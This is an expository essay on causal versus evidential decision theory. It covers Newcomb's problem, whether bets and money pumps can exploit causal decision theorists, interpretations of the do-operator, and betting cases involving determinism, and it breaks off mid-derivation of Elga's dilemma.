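# Exploitability of causal decision theory and the meaning of the do-operator

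## What causal decision theory says, and what counts as exploiting an agent

Causal decision theory (CDT) is a theory of rational choice under uncertainty. It ranks an agent's options by what each would bring about and counts the top-ranked option as the rational choice. Its main rival, evidential decision theory (EDT), ranks options by how good it would be to learn that one had chosen them. The two rankings nearly always agree in everyday decisions. They differ when a choice is evidence of something it does not cause, and philosophers have argued for about half a century over which ranking to follow in those cases. As part of this debate, critics of CDT have devised bets that a follower of the theory accepts and predictably loses money on. Defenders of CDT reply that the critics have misdescribed the theory, or that a rational agent can lose such bets while reasoning correctly.

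### Newcomb's problem

The debate grew out of a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and Nozick (1969) introduced to philosophers in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. An agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already forecast the agent's choice, and the forecast is very likely to be right. The opaque box holds the million if the predictor expected one-boxing and nothing if the predictor expected two-boxing. Its contents are fixed before the agent chooses, and the agent knows all of this.

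Two-boxing pays exactly $1,000 more than one-boxing, whichever forecast the predictor made. But one-boxers mostly leave with $1,000,000, while two-boxers mostly leave with $1,000. If the forecast is right with probability r whichever choice the agent makes, one-boxers average $1,000,000 × r and two-boxers average $1,000 + $1,000,000 × (1 − r). One-boxers therefore average more when r is above 0.5005, which is only slightly better than chance.

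The puzzle does not require a predictor. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, it has many realistic versions. In one, a medical condition and an attractive habit share a cause, so the habit is a sign of the condition but does not cause it. In another, two people who think exactly alike must each decide, in isolation, whether to cooperate with the other. Each one's cooperation is then good evidence of the other's but has no influence on it.

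### The two expectations

Gallow, in *Escaping the Cycle*, shrinks the puzzle to a size at which the sums are easy. There are two boxes, L (for "less") and M (for "more"), and the player may take only one of them. Box M always holds $10 more than box L:

| | Predictor forecast L | Predictor forecast M |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take L | $100 | $0 |
| Take M | $110 | $10 |

The predictor is 90% reliable, meaning that whichever box the player takes, the chance is 90% that the predictor forecast that box.

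Some notation helps here. A *state* is a way the world might be that the agent's present choice cannot affect. In this game there are two states, one for each forecast. Write K for a state, a for an act, and v(a, K) for the value of doing a when K holds, which here is just the number of dollars. On EDT the agent should choose the act with the highest *conditional expectation*, in which the agent updates all its probabilities on the news that it performs the act:

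conditional expectation of a = Σ P(K | a) × v(a, K), summing over the states K.

The expected value of taking box L is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90, and the expected value of taking box M is 0.1 × 110 + 0.9 × 10 = 20. A follower of EDT therefore takes L.

On CDT the agent should choose the act with the highest *causal expectation*, which leaves the probabilities of everything the act does not cause where they were:

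causal expectation of a = Σ P(K) × v(a, K), summing over the states K.

Authors who use causal models often write the weight in this formula as P(K | do(a)), where the do-operator sets the act to a and cuts the influences that would normally produce it. Let p be the player's probability that the predictor forecast L. The causal expectation of L is then 100p, and that of M is 110p + 10(1 − p) = 100p + 10, which is 10 higher for every value of p.

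The player's view of the forecast, and so the value of p, depends on what the player expects to do, and later arguments rely on this dependence. A player who is sure of taking M should set p at 0.1, and the causal expectations are then 10 for L and 20 for M. At even odds between the boxes they are 50 and 60, and for a player nearly sure of taking L they are close to 90 and 100. Both expectations change with p, but M's is always 10 higher, so a follower of CDT can make this choice without any opinion about what it will do, though that is not true of every problem.

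Gallow uses a story to defend the seemingly perverse choice of M, with an expectation of 20, over L, with an expectation of 90. Suppose the player is choosing on behalf of a poor orphan, Oliver, who has looked into the boxes but may not reveal what he saw. Oliver begs the player to take M, as he would whatever he had seen. A player who follows EDT takes L anyway. The producers of the game offer to let Oliver describe the contents, but the player refuses, because learning them would make the player switch to M, which the player still considers worse news than L. The producers then threaten to take $60 from Oliver unless the player listens. The player lets them take it, since 90 − 60 = 30 is still more than 20. Following EDT can therefore also lead to an embarrassing payment, which anyone who faults CDT for throwing money away should take into account.

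Oliver can see from his side of the boxes that the *causal dominance principle* applies. Under this principle, a rational agent does not choose an act if another act has a better outcome in every state. The principle follows from the causal formula because that formula multiplies the outcomes of both acts by the same weights, P(K). The conditional formula uses P(K | L) for one act and P(K | M) for the other, so an act can have the higher expected value even though it is $10 worse in every column of the table.

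The principle fails without its restriction to states. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, and so doesn't study. His reasoning fails because studying affects whether he passes, so passing and failing are not states in the required sense. In Newcomb's problem, the relevant division is by what the predictor forecast, not by whether the forecast is right. Neither option dominates under the second division, but that division is unsuitable because, once the forecast is in place, the agent's choice determines whether it is right.

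### Where the theory came from

Robert Stalnaker proposed the repair in a letter to David Lewis in 1972. He suggested replacing the probability of a state given an act with the probability of the conditional "if I were to do this act, that state would obtain". Taking one box would not change a forecast already made, so the conditional "if I were to take one box, the forecast would have been one-boxing" is exactly as probable as a one-boxing forecast. Gibbard and Harper developed the idea in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1981, first published in 1978). They distinguished an act's value as news from its usefulness in attaining the agent's goals, and argued that a rational agent maximises usefulness.

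Their version has trouble with acts whose outcomes depend on chance. Gallow's *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a bet that costs $100 and returns $1 if a coin lands heads. Perhaps there is no fact about how the coin would land if one took the bet. Then neither "I would lose $99" nor "I would lose $100" is true, so both get probability zero, and the bet has an expectation of zero despite a sure loss of at least $99. Lewis and Brian Skyrms avoided the problem by building causation into the states. For Skyrms, a state is a full specification of the relevant factors outside the agent's influence. For Lewis, in *Causal Decision Theory* (1981), it is a complete hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend on what the agent does, and such a hypothesis can specify chances where there are no definite outcomes. Both then averaged value over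 states, weighted by P(K), which is the causal formula above.

Lewis suspected that the versions of CDT were more alike than they looked, and Gallow's comparison supports this. The founders differ in how much they assume is settled about what would happen if one acted otherwise. Their formulas agree when it is settled which outcome each act would lead to. So in a game with sealed boxes and fixed payoffs, if a follower of Lewis's theory would lose money on a bet against CDT, a follower of Gibbard and Harper's would too.

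### Death in Damascus

The causal ranking is stable in Newcomb's problem, but Gibbard and Harper also described a case in which it is not, based on an old tale that Somerset Maugham had used in a play. In *Death in Damascus*, a man meets Death in the street in Damascus. Death looks surprised, then tells the man he is coming for him tomorrow. The man flees overnight to Aleppo, where Death knocks at his door the next day. The man says he thought Death would be looking for him in Damascus. Death replies that he had been surprised to see him there because their appointment was in Aleppo the next day.

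Gibbard and Harper turn the tale into a decision problem by supposing that the man knows how Death works. Death keeps an appointment book, and a person dies if and only if the book correctly names the city where he will be at the stated time. The entries are made weeks ahead, based on highly reliable predictions. The man knows that the book lists him for tomorrow. Going to Aleppo would be strong evidence that the book has him in Aleppo, and staying in Damascus would be strong evidence that it has him in Damascus.

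Neither city dominates, because each is better if the book names the other. Nothing the man does now will change the entry, so his causal ranking of the two cities depends entirely on which entry he thinks more probable, and this in turn depends on where he thinks he is going. As he leans towards Aleppo, he thinks it more likely that Death is waiting there, so the ranking shifts towards Damascus. If he then leans towards Damascus, the reverse happens. Most of the bets that critics have built against CDT exploit this instability in some form.

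### Losing money one could have kept

Exploiting an agent here means getting it to hand over money it was free to keep. The literature distinguishes several ways of doing this.

An *expected loss* is a loss on average that the agent takes on although it could have declined at no cost. A single bet can be enough, and the agent may still win it. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, acknowledge a weakness in using expected losses as evidence against CDT. CDT and EDT disagree about the right kind of expectation, so a defender of CDT can dispute the calculation that shows the bet loses on average.

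That reply is not available against a *Dutch book*, a set of bets, each of which the agent accepts, that together lose money whatever happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives a simple example. Someone is 51% confident that a certain sentence is true and also 51% confident that it is false. She will pay 51 cents for a bet that returns $1 if it is true, and another 51 cents for a bet that returns $1 if it is false. Exactly one of the bets pays out, so she spends $1.02 to get back $1. Her mistake is that her probabilities add up to more than one. Hájek, in *Dutch Book Arguments*, stresses a companion theorem, which John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman proved independently in 1955: if a person's betting prices obey the laws of probability, no set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. A follower of CDT can obey those laws. A Dutch book against CDT therefore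 has to exploit some other flaw, and critics look for it in the connection between what the agent does and what the bets pay.

A *money pump* is a series of trades in which an agent pays for an option it could have had for free. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes a new professor in 1955 with three possible contracts: A, a full professorship at $5,000; B, an associate professorship at $5,500; and C, an assistant professorship at $6,000. He prefers A to B and B to C, because each step up in prestige costs him only a little salary. But he prefers C to A, because the difference in salary between them is large. He starts with A. The dean lets him swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A, taking a $20 bribe each time. The professor ends up with A again and $60 poorer, and the dean can repeat the cycle.

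This professor looks only at the trade in front of him. Had he known the dean's whole plan, he could have seen where the trades were leading and stopped. *Sophisticated choice* means choosing now in light of what one predicts one will choose later. It defeats the simple pump, but not every pump. Suppose the dean announces three offers in advance. The professor may first pay a small fee to keep A and end the meeting. If he declines, he may swap A for B and end the meeting. If he declines again, he may swap A for C. A sophisticated professor reasons backward from the last offer, where he would take C over A. At the second offer, he would therefore be choosing between B and C, and he would take B. So at the first offer he is choosing between B and A minus the fee, and if the fee is small enough he prefers to pay it. His foresight leads him to pay for a contract he could have kept for free by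 declining all three offers.

### When a loss counts against a theory

Losing money doesn't show that an agent is irrational if somebody cheated it, and the critics accept conditions meant to rule out cheating. The agent must know the rules. Gustafsson requires that it know the entire set-up in advance, and Oesterheld and Conitzer require that no later offer surprise it. The agent must also be able to decline without losing anything. A robber can take money from followers of every theory, so losses to a robber don't show which theory is true.

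Hájek objects to the ordinary Dutch book argument on the grounds that a person with incoherent probabilities can refuse to bet with the bookmaker, so it is unclear that her probabilities do her any practical harm. Against CDT, the freedom to decline helps the critic. The agent knows that it may walk away, but the bet has a higher causal expectation than walking away, so an agent that refuses the bet is no longer following the theory.

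The last condition is that the bookmaker should know no more than the agent, because losing to someone with inside information is bad luck. A bookmaker who has forecast the agent's choice appears to break this condition, since she knows what she put in the boxes. Oesterheld and Conitzer avoid this problem by having an outside predictor fill the boxes and give them to a seller who never looks inside. The seller and the agent then have the same information about the contents, and the agent loses as much as before.

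Newcomb's problem is not exploitation by these standards, because the two-boxer risks no money and leaves with at least $1,000. Oesterheld and Conitzer observe that charging admission would not change this, because a follower of CDT can foresee that the opaque box will be empty and will not pay more than $1,000 to play. In Gallow's small version, the agent foresees taking M, expects to win $20 on average, and will pay at most $20 to play.

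Two-boxers usually end up poorer than one-boxers, who get the million. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, Lewis replied on behalf of two-boxers that they never had any choice about the million: "the riches were reserved for the irrational." Whether being poorer is itself a mark of irrationality is disputed, and Bales, in *Richness and Rationality* (2018), agrees with Lewis that the taunt in Lewis's title does not settle the question. In any case, Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that for any decision theory, one can imagine a benefactor who pays people simply for following a different one. This would leave the theory's followers poorer than others, but it would not get them to give up money they already have.

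The distinction also matters in practice. A defender of CDT can dismiss Newcomb's problem as a situation nobody is likely to face. But if followers of CDT would willingly take a losing bet, other people could profit from offering it and would have an incentive to seek them out.

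## What the do-operator computes, and what it might mean

The do-operator comes from a branch of statistics that uses diagrams to study cause and effect. It is exactly defined, so anyone with a diagram of a choice can calculate P(K | do(a)), the weight that causal decision theorists put on a state. The meaning of that number is less clear when the person calculating it is also the person about to act. Philosophers have read do() as a literal interference with the chooser, as a bare rule for comparing acts, as shorthand for the older sums over states, and as an operation on whatever produces the choice. On some of these readings, but not others, an agent who takes a losing bet has made a factual mistake about its own situation.

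### Setting the act

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. The arrows may not form a loop. The small game with boxes L and M needs four variables: the player's disposition D when the predictor examined it, the forecast F, the box A that the player takes, and the payoff V. Arrows run from D to F and A, and from F and A to V. F and A match so often because D is their common cause, but no arrow joins them, since the forecast came before the act and the predictor does not control the player.

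Users of these graphs assume the *causal Markov condition*: given its direct causes, each variable is probabilistically independent of everything except its own effects, near or remote. The probability of any complete description then splits into one factor per variable:

P(D, F, A, V) = P(D) × P(F | D) × P(A | D) × P(V | F, A).

Suppose that D settles which box the player takes, that the predictor reads D correctly nine times in ten, and that the player thinks the two dispositions equally likely. Four cases are possible:

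| Disposition | Forecast | Box taken | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L | L | L | 0.45 |
| L | M | L | 0.05 |
| M | L | M | 0.05 |
| M | M | M | 0.45 |

To condition on taking L, the player removes the two rows where the box taken is M and rescales the others to add up to one. The probability of an L forecast becomes 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.9.

To apply do(L), the player deletes the arrow into A, sets A to L, and multiplies the factors that remain:

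P(D, F, V | do(L)) = P(D) × P(F | D) × P(V | F, L).

Applying do(L) removes the factor P(A | D). All four rows keep their old probabilities, but the box taken is now L in every row. So P(F = L | do(L)) = 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.5, the same as the prior probability of an L forecast. This gives the causal expectations already worked out for even odds, 50 for L and 60 for M. If the player had given the L disposition a probability of only 0.2, both the prior probability of an L forecast and P(F = L | do(L)) would have been 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, while P(F = L | L) would have stayed at 0.9.

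Half of the probability is now on cases in which a player disposed to take M takes L. The original model gave those cases no probability, and much of the disagreement about do() is over how to interpret them.

Statisticians have a good reason to want the probabilities that do() computes. In *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, Schwarz imagines that people who take a certain substance get a certain disease less often, but only because people who care about their health both take the substance and exercise. In an experiment, researchers would pay some people to take it and give the rest a placebo. Taking the substance would then not indicate that someone cares about their health, so the correlation should vanish. With do(), a statistician can predict that result from the graph without running the experiment.

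A slightly different construction gives the same numbers. It adds a node I with an arrow into A. The node has an idle setting, under which D determines the act as usual, and other settings that fix the act at L or at M. Nothing in the graph causes I, so its setting is no evidence about D or F, and conditioning on "I is set to L" gives exactly what do(L) gave. In *Intervening is Conditioning*, Huber defends the general thesis that probabilities after an intervention are conditional probabilities of a certain kind.

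### Glymour and Meek's proposal

This second construction suggested a way to settle the quarrel between CDT and EDT. Glymour and Meek, in *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), argued that much of the debate is misplaced because it depends on the difference between conditioning on an event and conditioning on an action to bring that event about. Both camps can then maximise conditional expectation. A player who conditions on taking each option calculates expectations of 90 for L and 20 for M, while one who conditions on intervening to take each option calculates 50 and 60. The remaining factual question is whether an intervention occurs when somebody decides. Glymour and Meek thought the answer depended on the causes at work in the particular case.

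Judea Pearl, who introduced the do() notation, took up the proposal in his book *Causality* but dropped the neutrality. According to Stern (2016), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs*, Pearl regards it as common sense that people who are choosing treat their acts as interventions. Pearl's rule is to choose the act with the highest value of

Σ P(y | do(a)) × v(y), summing over the outcomes y.

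Hitchcock's *Conditioning, intervening, and decision* (2016) also revisited the proposal and extended it to choices involving crystal balls and time travellers. Stern reports that Hitchcock's larger recommendation is to draw the causal model before discussing a decision problem, so that the assumptions are explicit.

If Glymour and Meek are right, many of the bets used to criticize CDT are not strong objections to it. An agent that loses money because it mistook its choice for an intervention has a false belief, and no theory of choice protects agents from false beliefs. But this argument works only if "intervention" means the same thing in a decision as in an experiment.

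### An intervention from outside

Suppose the predictor has examined the player and filled the boxes, and then a stranger it did not foresee seizes control of the player's arm. If the stranger moves the arm to L, the probability that the forecast was L is the prior, 0.5, so the expected payoff is $50. The expected payoff for moving it to M is $60. Every number that do() produces is right for the stranger. The player's position is different, because nine out of ten players who take L of their own accord were forecast to take it. Read literally, do(L) describes an interruption of the choice the player is trying to make.

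Many everyday choices do fit the literal reading. In one of Stern's examples, Moriah wants yellowish skin for a zombie costume. Iron deficiency causes both yellowish skin and fatigue, so yellowish skin is a sign of fatigue to come. Moriah knows that her decision to dye her skin has nothing to do with her iron levels, so she can ignore the correlation. Her decision, like the researchers' payments in the experiment, comes from outside the mechanism that produced the correlation.

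Schwarz argues that a chooser cannot count on this, because an intervention on A requires some cause of A that is independent of D, and there may not be one. The predictor might make mistakes because D leaves the act partly open or because the predictor reads D imperfectly. In the model above, D settles the act completely and the mistakes come only from the predictor's reading, so there is nothing in the world for do(L) to refer to. The player still has a choice to make, unless a real choice must be free of prior causes, which Schwarz sees no reason to accept. Almost nobody thinks that robots have such freedom, yet robots face decisions, and one reason people study decision theory is to program them.

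Even where an independent cause exists, it may be the wrong kind. Schwarz supposes that random electromagnetic fluctuations in the player's muscles occasionally send the hand to the other box. The fluctuations are independent of D, so they are interventions in the technical sense. A player who conditions on do(L) is then asking how things would go if a twitch carried the hand to L. The twitches do not depend on anything the player believes or wants, so it would be odd to judge a deliberate choice by how well an involuntary movement would turn out.

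Stern keeps the literal reading and accepts its consequences. Suppose that the predictor in the original Newcomb's problem is right 95% of the time and errs only when the air pressure fluctuates. An agent cannot influence the air pressure, so on Stern's view the agent is not intervening and should use conditional expectations, which are $950,000 for taking one box and $51,000 for taking both. The published version of the argument, *Decision and Intervention* (Stern 2019), starts from the same idea that a single rule gives causal advice to agents who regard themselves as intervening and evidential advice to agents who do not.

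Agents are often unsure whether they are intervening. One could average the two calculations, weighting each by the agent's confidence that it applies. With the 95% predictor, two-boxing then comes out ahead only if the agent is more than 899/900 sure of intervening. Stern objects to this averaging. Moriah may suspect that an obsession with Halloween is influencing her decision, and so be unsure whether she is intervening. The average would make her worry about fatigue too, even though she knows her iron levels don't influence her decision. Stern instead evaluates the *intention* to act under each hypothesis about what may have caused it.

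The drawback is that this conflicts with a common judgment about smoking. R. A. Fisher once entertained the hypothesis that a gene causes both smoking and lung cancer, and that smoking itself is harmless. Most philosophers, including many defenders of EDT, think that if this were true, a person who enjoys smoking should smoke. On Stern's rule, someone who suspects that the gene influences her intention has a reason to abstain. The literal reading keeps the use of do() accurate by restricting it to choices that the relevant causes have not influenced. Very few choices meet that condition when a good predictor is involved, so an agent who followed the reading consistently would often end up choosing what EDT recommends.

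### A rule for comparing acts

A defender of CDT can read do(a) as a kind of supposition, without claiming that choices are interventions. On this reading, do(a) is an instruction to hold fixed the probability of everything the act does not cause and ask how well the act would then turn out. Stern presents this view in *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice* as an alternative to Glymour and Meek's approach: P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y under a special kind of supposition, not a conditional probability. Nothing in the world has to correspond to the deleted arrow. A player can be certain that D produces the act and still suppose the act without D, but when the past already settles the choice, it is hard to say which facts the supposition should keep.

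Schwarz's complaints about missing interventions and muscle twitches do not apply to this reading. Even *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), which criticizes CDT and proposes a rival, grants that the graph is dispensable. Its argument that a follower of CDT takes both boxes requires only that the act be causally independent of the prediction.

The weakness is that a rule needs a justification. A player who calculates 50 for L also knows that people who take L average $90, and needs a reason to go by the 50. The usual reason is the dominance argument, which may be a good one but doesn't depend on the do-operator. On this reading, do() just expresses the causal theorist's conclusion, so it gives someone who doubts that conclusion no new reason to accept it.

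Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, object that the rule is also underspecified. It requires a graph in which the agent's act is a single node, but an accurate description of an artificial agent would contain transistors, and someone would have to decide which of them count as "the act". A graph with one simple act node also leaves out the effects of the choosing itself, such as the machine overheating because some choices take more computation than others. They think that a better graph could perhaps include such effects, but they do not find it obvious how to draw one.

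Defenders of EDT say that careful conditioning can reproduce the good results of do(). If a gene explains the correlation between smoking and cancer, then smoking is not evidence of cancer among people who have the gene, or among people who lack it. EDT therefore permits smoking for an agent who already knows whether they have the gene. Ellery Eells argued that the agent only needs to notice a "tickle", the urge through which the gene operates. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, argues that this strategy fails in ordinary situations, with no predictor and no odd correlations, where the best option is clearly one that will not influence the outcome the agent cares about.

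According to Vassend, EDT cannot represent such a situation. The probability of a good outcome E is the average of P(E | a) over the available acts, weighted by how likely the agent is to perform each. If one act leaves the probability of E unchanged, then either every act does or some other act raises it. An act that is irrelevant to E can therefore never be the single best way of pursuing E.

A patient has a 70% chance of recovering untreated, and each of two available drugs would cut that chance to 50%. A doctor who is 80% sure of prescribing nothing should put the probability of recovery at 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.66. Conditional on prescribing nothing, it rises to 0.7. EDT gives the right advice, but it has to count doing nothing as favouring recovery. The doctor is more likely to reason that neither drug will help, so it is best to leave the patient alone. With an intervention node,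 the doctor can start from the 70% probability of recovery on the idle setting and see that either drug would lower it.

A defender of EDT may reply that only the advice matters, and that EDT is not a theory of how people arrive at their probabilities. Vassend answers that the theories differ only if there are limits on how each side may obtain its probabilities, and that a complete theory should capture why an act is rational as well as which act is. He also points out that people often lack precise probabilities. This last reply seems the most persuasive, since a doctor without exact figures has only causal reasoning to go on. But it supports do() in cases where nobody is forecasting the agent's choice, and gives no reason to keep using do() once a predictor has filled the boxes.

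### Back to sums over states

Schwarz's remaining objection, which he credits to Stern, concerns agents who are unsure of the chances. Suppose a woman is certain that Fisher's hypothesis is true and that her choice is an intervention. She has credence 0.5 in each of two hypotheses about the chances. On H1, the chance that she intervenes to abstain from smoking is 0.9, and so is the chance that she stays healthy. On H2, both chances are 0.1. The two events are independent on each hypothesis, so neither influences the other.

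She now supposes that she intervenes to abstain. This is evidence for H1, whose probability rises to 0.9 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.9. Her probability of staying healthy is then

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

If she supposes that she does not intervene to abstain, the same steps give 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. So if she follows Glymour and Meek's advice and conditions on the intervention, she will abstain for the sake of her health, although she is certain that abstaining won't improve it. Deleting the arrows into her act doesn't remove the correlation, because it comes from her uncertainty about which model is true, not from any arrow within a model.

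Stern's remedy is to calculate within each causal hypothesis K and only then take the average:

expected value of a = Σ P(K) × Σ P(y | do(a), K) × v(y),

where the outer sum runs over hypotheses and the inner one over outcomes. The woman's chance of staying healthy is 0.9 under H1 and 0.1 under H2 whatever she does. The average is 0.5 for both acts, and the pleasure of smoking decides the matter.

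Schwarz points out that this formula guards against spurious correlations twice, once by averaging over hypotheses and once with do(). He thinks the averaging is enough. In the small game, let one hypothesis be that the forecast was certainly L and the other that it was certainly M. Within either hypothesis the act is no longer evidence about the forecast, since the forecast is already certain. Ordinary conditioning then gives the familiar causal expectations, with M $10 ahead of L, and the calculation made no use of do(). It is also Skyrms's formula, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy writes as

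Σ P(K) × Σ P(c | K, a) × v(c, K, a),

with K for a state, as before, and c for the factors the agent may affect. On Schwarz's view, causal models are useful to decision theory as a precise way of stating Lewis's and Skyrms's hypotheses, while the idea of an intervention is both troublesome and redundant.

The simplification depends on how finely one divides the hypotheses. Suppose the player considers only one hypothesis, the four-row model given earlier, in which both forecasts have a chance of 0.5. Conditioning inside that model gives 90 and 20, which favors L. Getting 50 and 60 requires do(). Schwarz replies that the contents of the boxes are no longer a matter of chance when the player chooses, so a hypothesis about present chances should specify those contents.

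Stern wants to keep do() for almost the opposite reason. Lewis's hypotheses have to be complete, and nobody can think in such detail, whereas a causal model can be small as long as it includes the common causes of its variables. This is a fair point about smokers who know nothing of their genes, but it matters less for sealed boxes, where there are only two forecasts to list. A follower of CDT who stops talking about interventions will still prefer M to L by $10 and accept the same bets.

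### Intervening further back

The do-operator works on any node, and the advice depends on which one the agent sets. Nothing points into D in the graph, so setting D deletes no arrows, and D still affects both the forecast and the act. Under do(D = L), the player takes L and the predictor forecasts L with probability 0.9, so the expected payoff is $90. Under do(D = M), the expected payoff is $20, so the player should be the sort of person who takes L.

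Those are EDT's figures, but intervening on the disposition does not always agree with EDT. Suppose that Fisher's gene works by shaping the disposition to smoke. Intervening on the disposition deletes the arrow from the gene to the disposition, so smoking is not evidence of cancer and the agent should smoke. This intervention therefore gives the same answer as EDT in Newcomb's problem and the same answer as CDT in the smoking problem, a combination that many people find attractive. *Functional Decision Theory* builds a theory on a related idea, in which the agent chooses the output of the decision procedure that the predictor has modelled. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) represents EDT, CDT and functional decision theory as three operations on a single graph of Newcomb's problem.

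Soares and Fallenstein use two identical programs to show that the best choice can depend on where the intervention is made. Each program must cooperate or defect without communicating with the other. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. If p is the probability that the other program cooperates, the causal expected payoff is 2p for cooperating and 2p + 1 for defecting, so a program that follows CDT defects. A programmer who can alter one program after the copying should make it defect. But a programmer who is writing the code that both will run should make it cooperate, since each program then gets 2 instead of 1.

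A causal theorist will say that the player standing in front of the boxes is like the programmer who arrives after the copying. The predictor has already examined D, and the player can no longer change what the predictor saw. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a compromise in which it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box before the prediction, and still rational to take both boxes when the time comes. On this view, do(D) gives the correct answer to a question about character or design, but the player now faces a different question, about which boxes to take.

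Supporters of intervening further back can reply that the relevant node is the algorithm itself, not a past state of the player's brain. The player is running that algorithm now and the predictor ran it earlier, so the player settles its output by deciding. This fits the case of the identical programs well. But an algorithm in this sense is an abstract object, and an arrow from it to last week's forecast is not causal in any ordinary sense, so Soares and Fallenstein call the connection logical. Graph surgery then also needs an account of when two physical processes count as running the same algorithm, and it is not clear what that account would be when a human psychologist predicts a human player.

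Between the disposition and the movement of the hand lies the intention, and here the timing of the forecast matters. Suppose first that the predictor worked from an essay the player wrote last year. The player's present intention has no effect on the forecast, so setting the intention gives the same result as setting the act. Now suppose that the predictor watches the player's face during the decision and fills the boxes, with 90% accuracy, just before the hand moves. The intention is then an ordinary cause of the forecast. With even odds on the forecast to begin with, and an intention that always leads to the matching act, the results are:

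| What the player supposes | Value of L | Value of M | Better box |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| News of which box the player takes | 90 | 20 | L |
| do() on the movement of the hand | 50 | 60 | M |
| do() on the intention, forecast from an old essay | 50 | 60 | M |
| do() on the intention, forecast from the player's face | 90 | 20 | L |
| do() on the disposition the predictor examined | 90 | 20 | L |

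A causal theorist can take L from the face-reader, because deciding on L helps to put $100 in the box. The theorist only has to treat the decision, rather than the hand movement, as what the player controls. A critic who wants to show that CDT loses money to a predictor must therefore ensure that the forecast was complete before the decision began.

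## What to hold fixed when the past settles the choice

It is usually easy to say what the do-operator holds fixed, such as the contents of a sealed box. It is harder when the agent believes in determinism, the view that the laws of nature and the state of the world at any one time fix everything that happens. Neither the past nor the laws are effects of the agent's choice, so both should stay as they are. But together they permit only one choice, so the agent can't hold both fixed while comparing two or more options.

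### A bet on the past

Arif Ahmed, a philosopher who defends EDT, builds a betting case from this difficulty in *Causal Decision Theory and the Fixity of the Past* (2013). In it, an agent who follows CDT takes a bet it is certain to lose when it could have taken one it was certain to win. Ahmed concludes that the case refutes CDT. Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* simplifies the case by making the agent certain of determinism.

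The agent must either raise its arm or keep it down. Each act is a bet on P, the proposition that yesterday's state of the universe and the actual laws of nature together guaranteed that the arm would stay down.

| | P is true | P is false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raise the arm | win $10 | lose $1 |
| Keep it down | win $1 | lose $10 |

P is about yesterday and the laws, which the agent cannot influence, so P and its negation seem to be states in the required sense. Raising the arm pays $9 more in each column. If p is the agent's probability for P, the causal expectations are

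raise: 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1

keep down: p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10.

A follower of CDT therefore raises its arm, whatever the value of p. But given determinism, the arm goes up only if P is false. The agent knows before it chooses that everyone who raises an arm loses $1 and everyone who keeps it down wins $1.

If the causal calculation is wrong, the mistake is using the same p for both acts. This gives weight to winning $10 with the arm up and to losing $10 with the arm down, and neither can happen. In Newcomb's problem the corresponding cases are only improbable, since a predictor can make a mistake and a person disposed to take one box can take two. Here the meaning of P rules them out. An agent who is sure of raising its arm sets p at 0 and justifies the choice on the grounds that keeping the arm down would have cost $10, although it is certain that nobody who keeps an arm down loses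 anything.

One way to resist is to deny that P would have stayed the same. Suppose the arm in fact stays down. If it had gone up, then either the past would have been different or something would have broken the laws. Lewis held that the past would have been the same until just before the act, and then a small "miracle", a breach of the laws, would have raised the arm. P keeps its truth value, so raising the arm still comes out $9 ahead. Cian Dorr argues instead that the laws would have held and the past would have been slightly different all the way back. Schwarz, in *Fixing the Past and the Laws*, points out that Gibbard and Harper's formula then gives the answer Ahmed wants. If the arm had gone up, the past would have been one that leads to a raised arm, and P would have been false.

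This leaves a similar problem. P combines the actual laws with whatever the past might have been, and Kment offers a second bet on a proposition that combines the actual past with whatever the laws might have been. On Dorr's view, the laws would have been the same whichever act the agent chose, so the new proposition keeps its truth value and the follower of CDT again takes the losing side. Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, rejects the forced choice between different laws and a different past, and develops a theory of counterfactuals on which neither the laws nor the initial conditions would have been different. That respects the causal theorist's conviction that people control neither, but that conviction also makes P look like a state.

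### Elga's dilemma

In *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, Adam Elga (2022) argues that no account of supposition can rescue causal decision theory if the account has to deliver two verdicts that causal theorists want. Let D be a deterministic theory of physics that the agent has good reason to believe. In the first problem, the agent affirms D by raising its hand or denies D by keeping its hand down, and it seems that the agent should affirm D. The second is a Newcomb problem. Let H be the proposition that the distant past was of a kind that, under D, leads to a raised hand. The agent receives a large prize m if H is true, whatever it does, and a small bonus t for keeping its hand down. A causal theorist should take the bonus.

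Fusco, in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, restates the proof with a prize of k for a correct answer in the first problem. Write the probabilities that the agent uses when it supposes each act as follows:

| Supposed act | D, H | not D, H | D, not H | not D, not H |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raise the hand | a | b | 0 | c |
| Keep it down | 0 | d | e | f |

The zeros mark the combinations that D excludes. If D is true, the hand goes up when H is true and stays down when H is false.

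Affirming D has an expected value of ka, and denying it has an expected value of k(d + f). The agent affirms D only if

a > d + f.

In the second problem, raising the hand is worth m(a + b) and keeping it down is worth md + t. If the agent is to take the bonus however small it is, then

a + b ≤ d.

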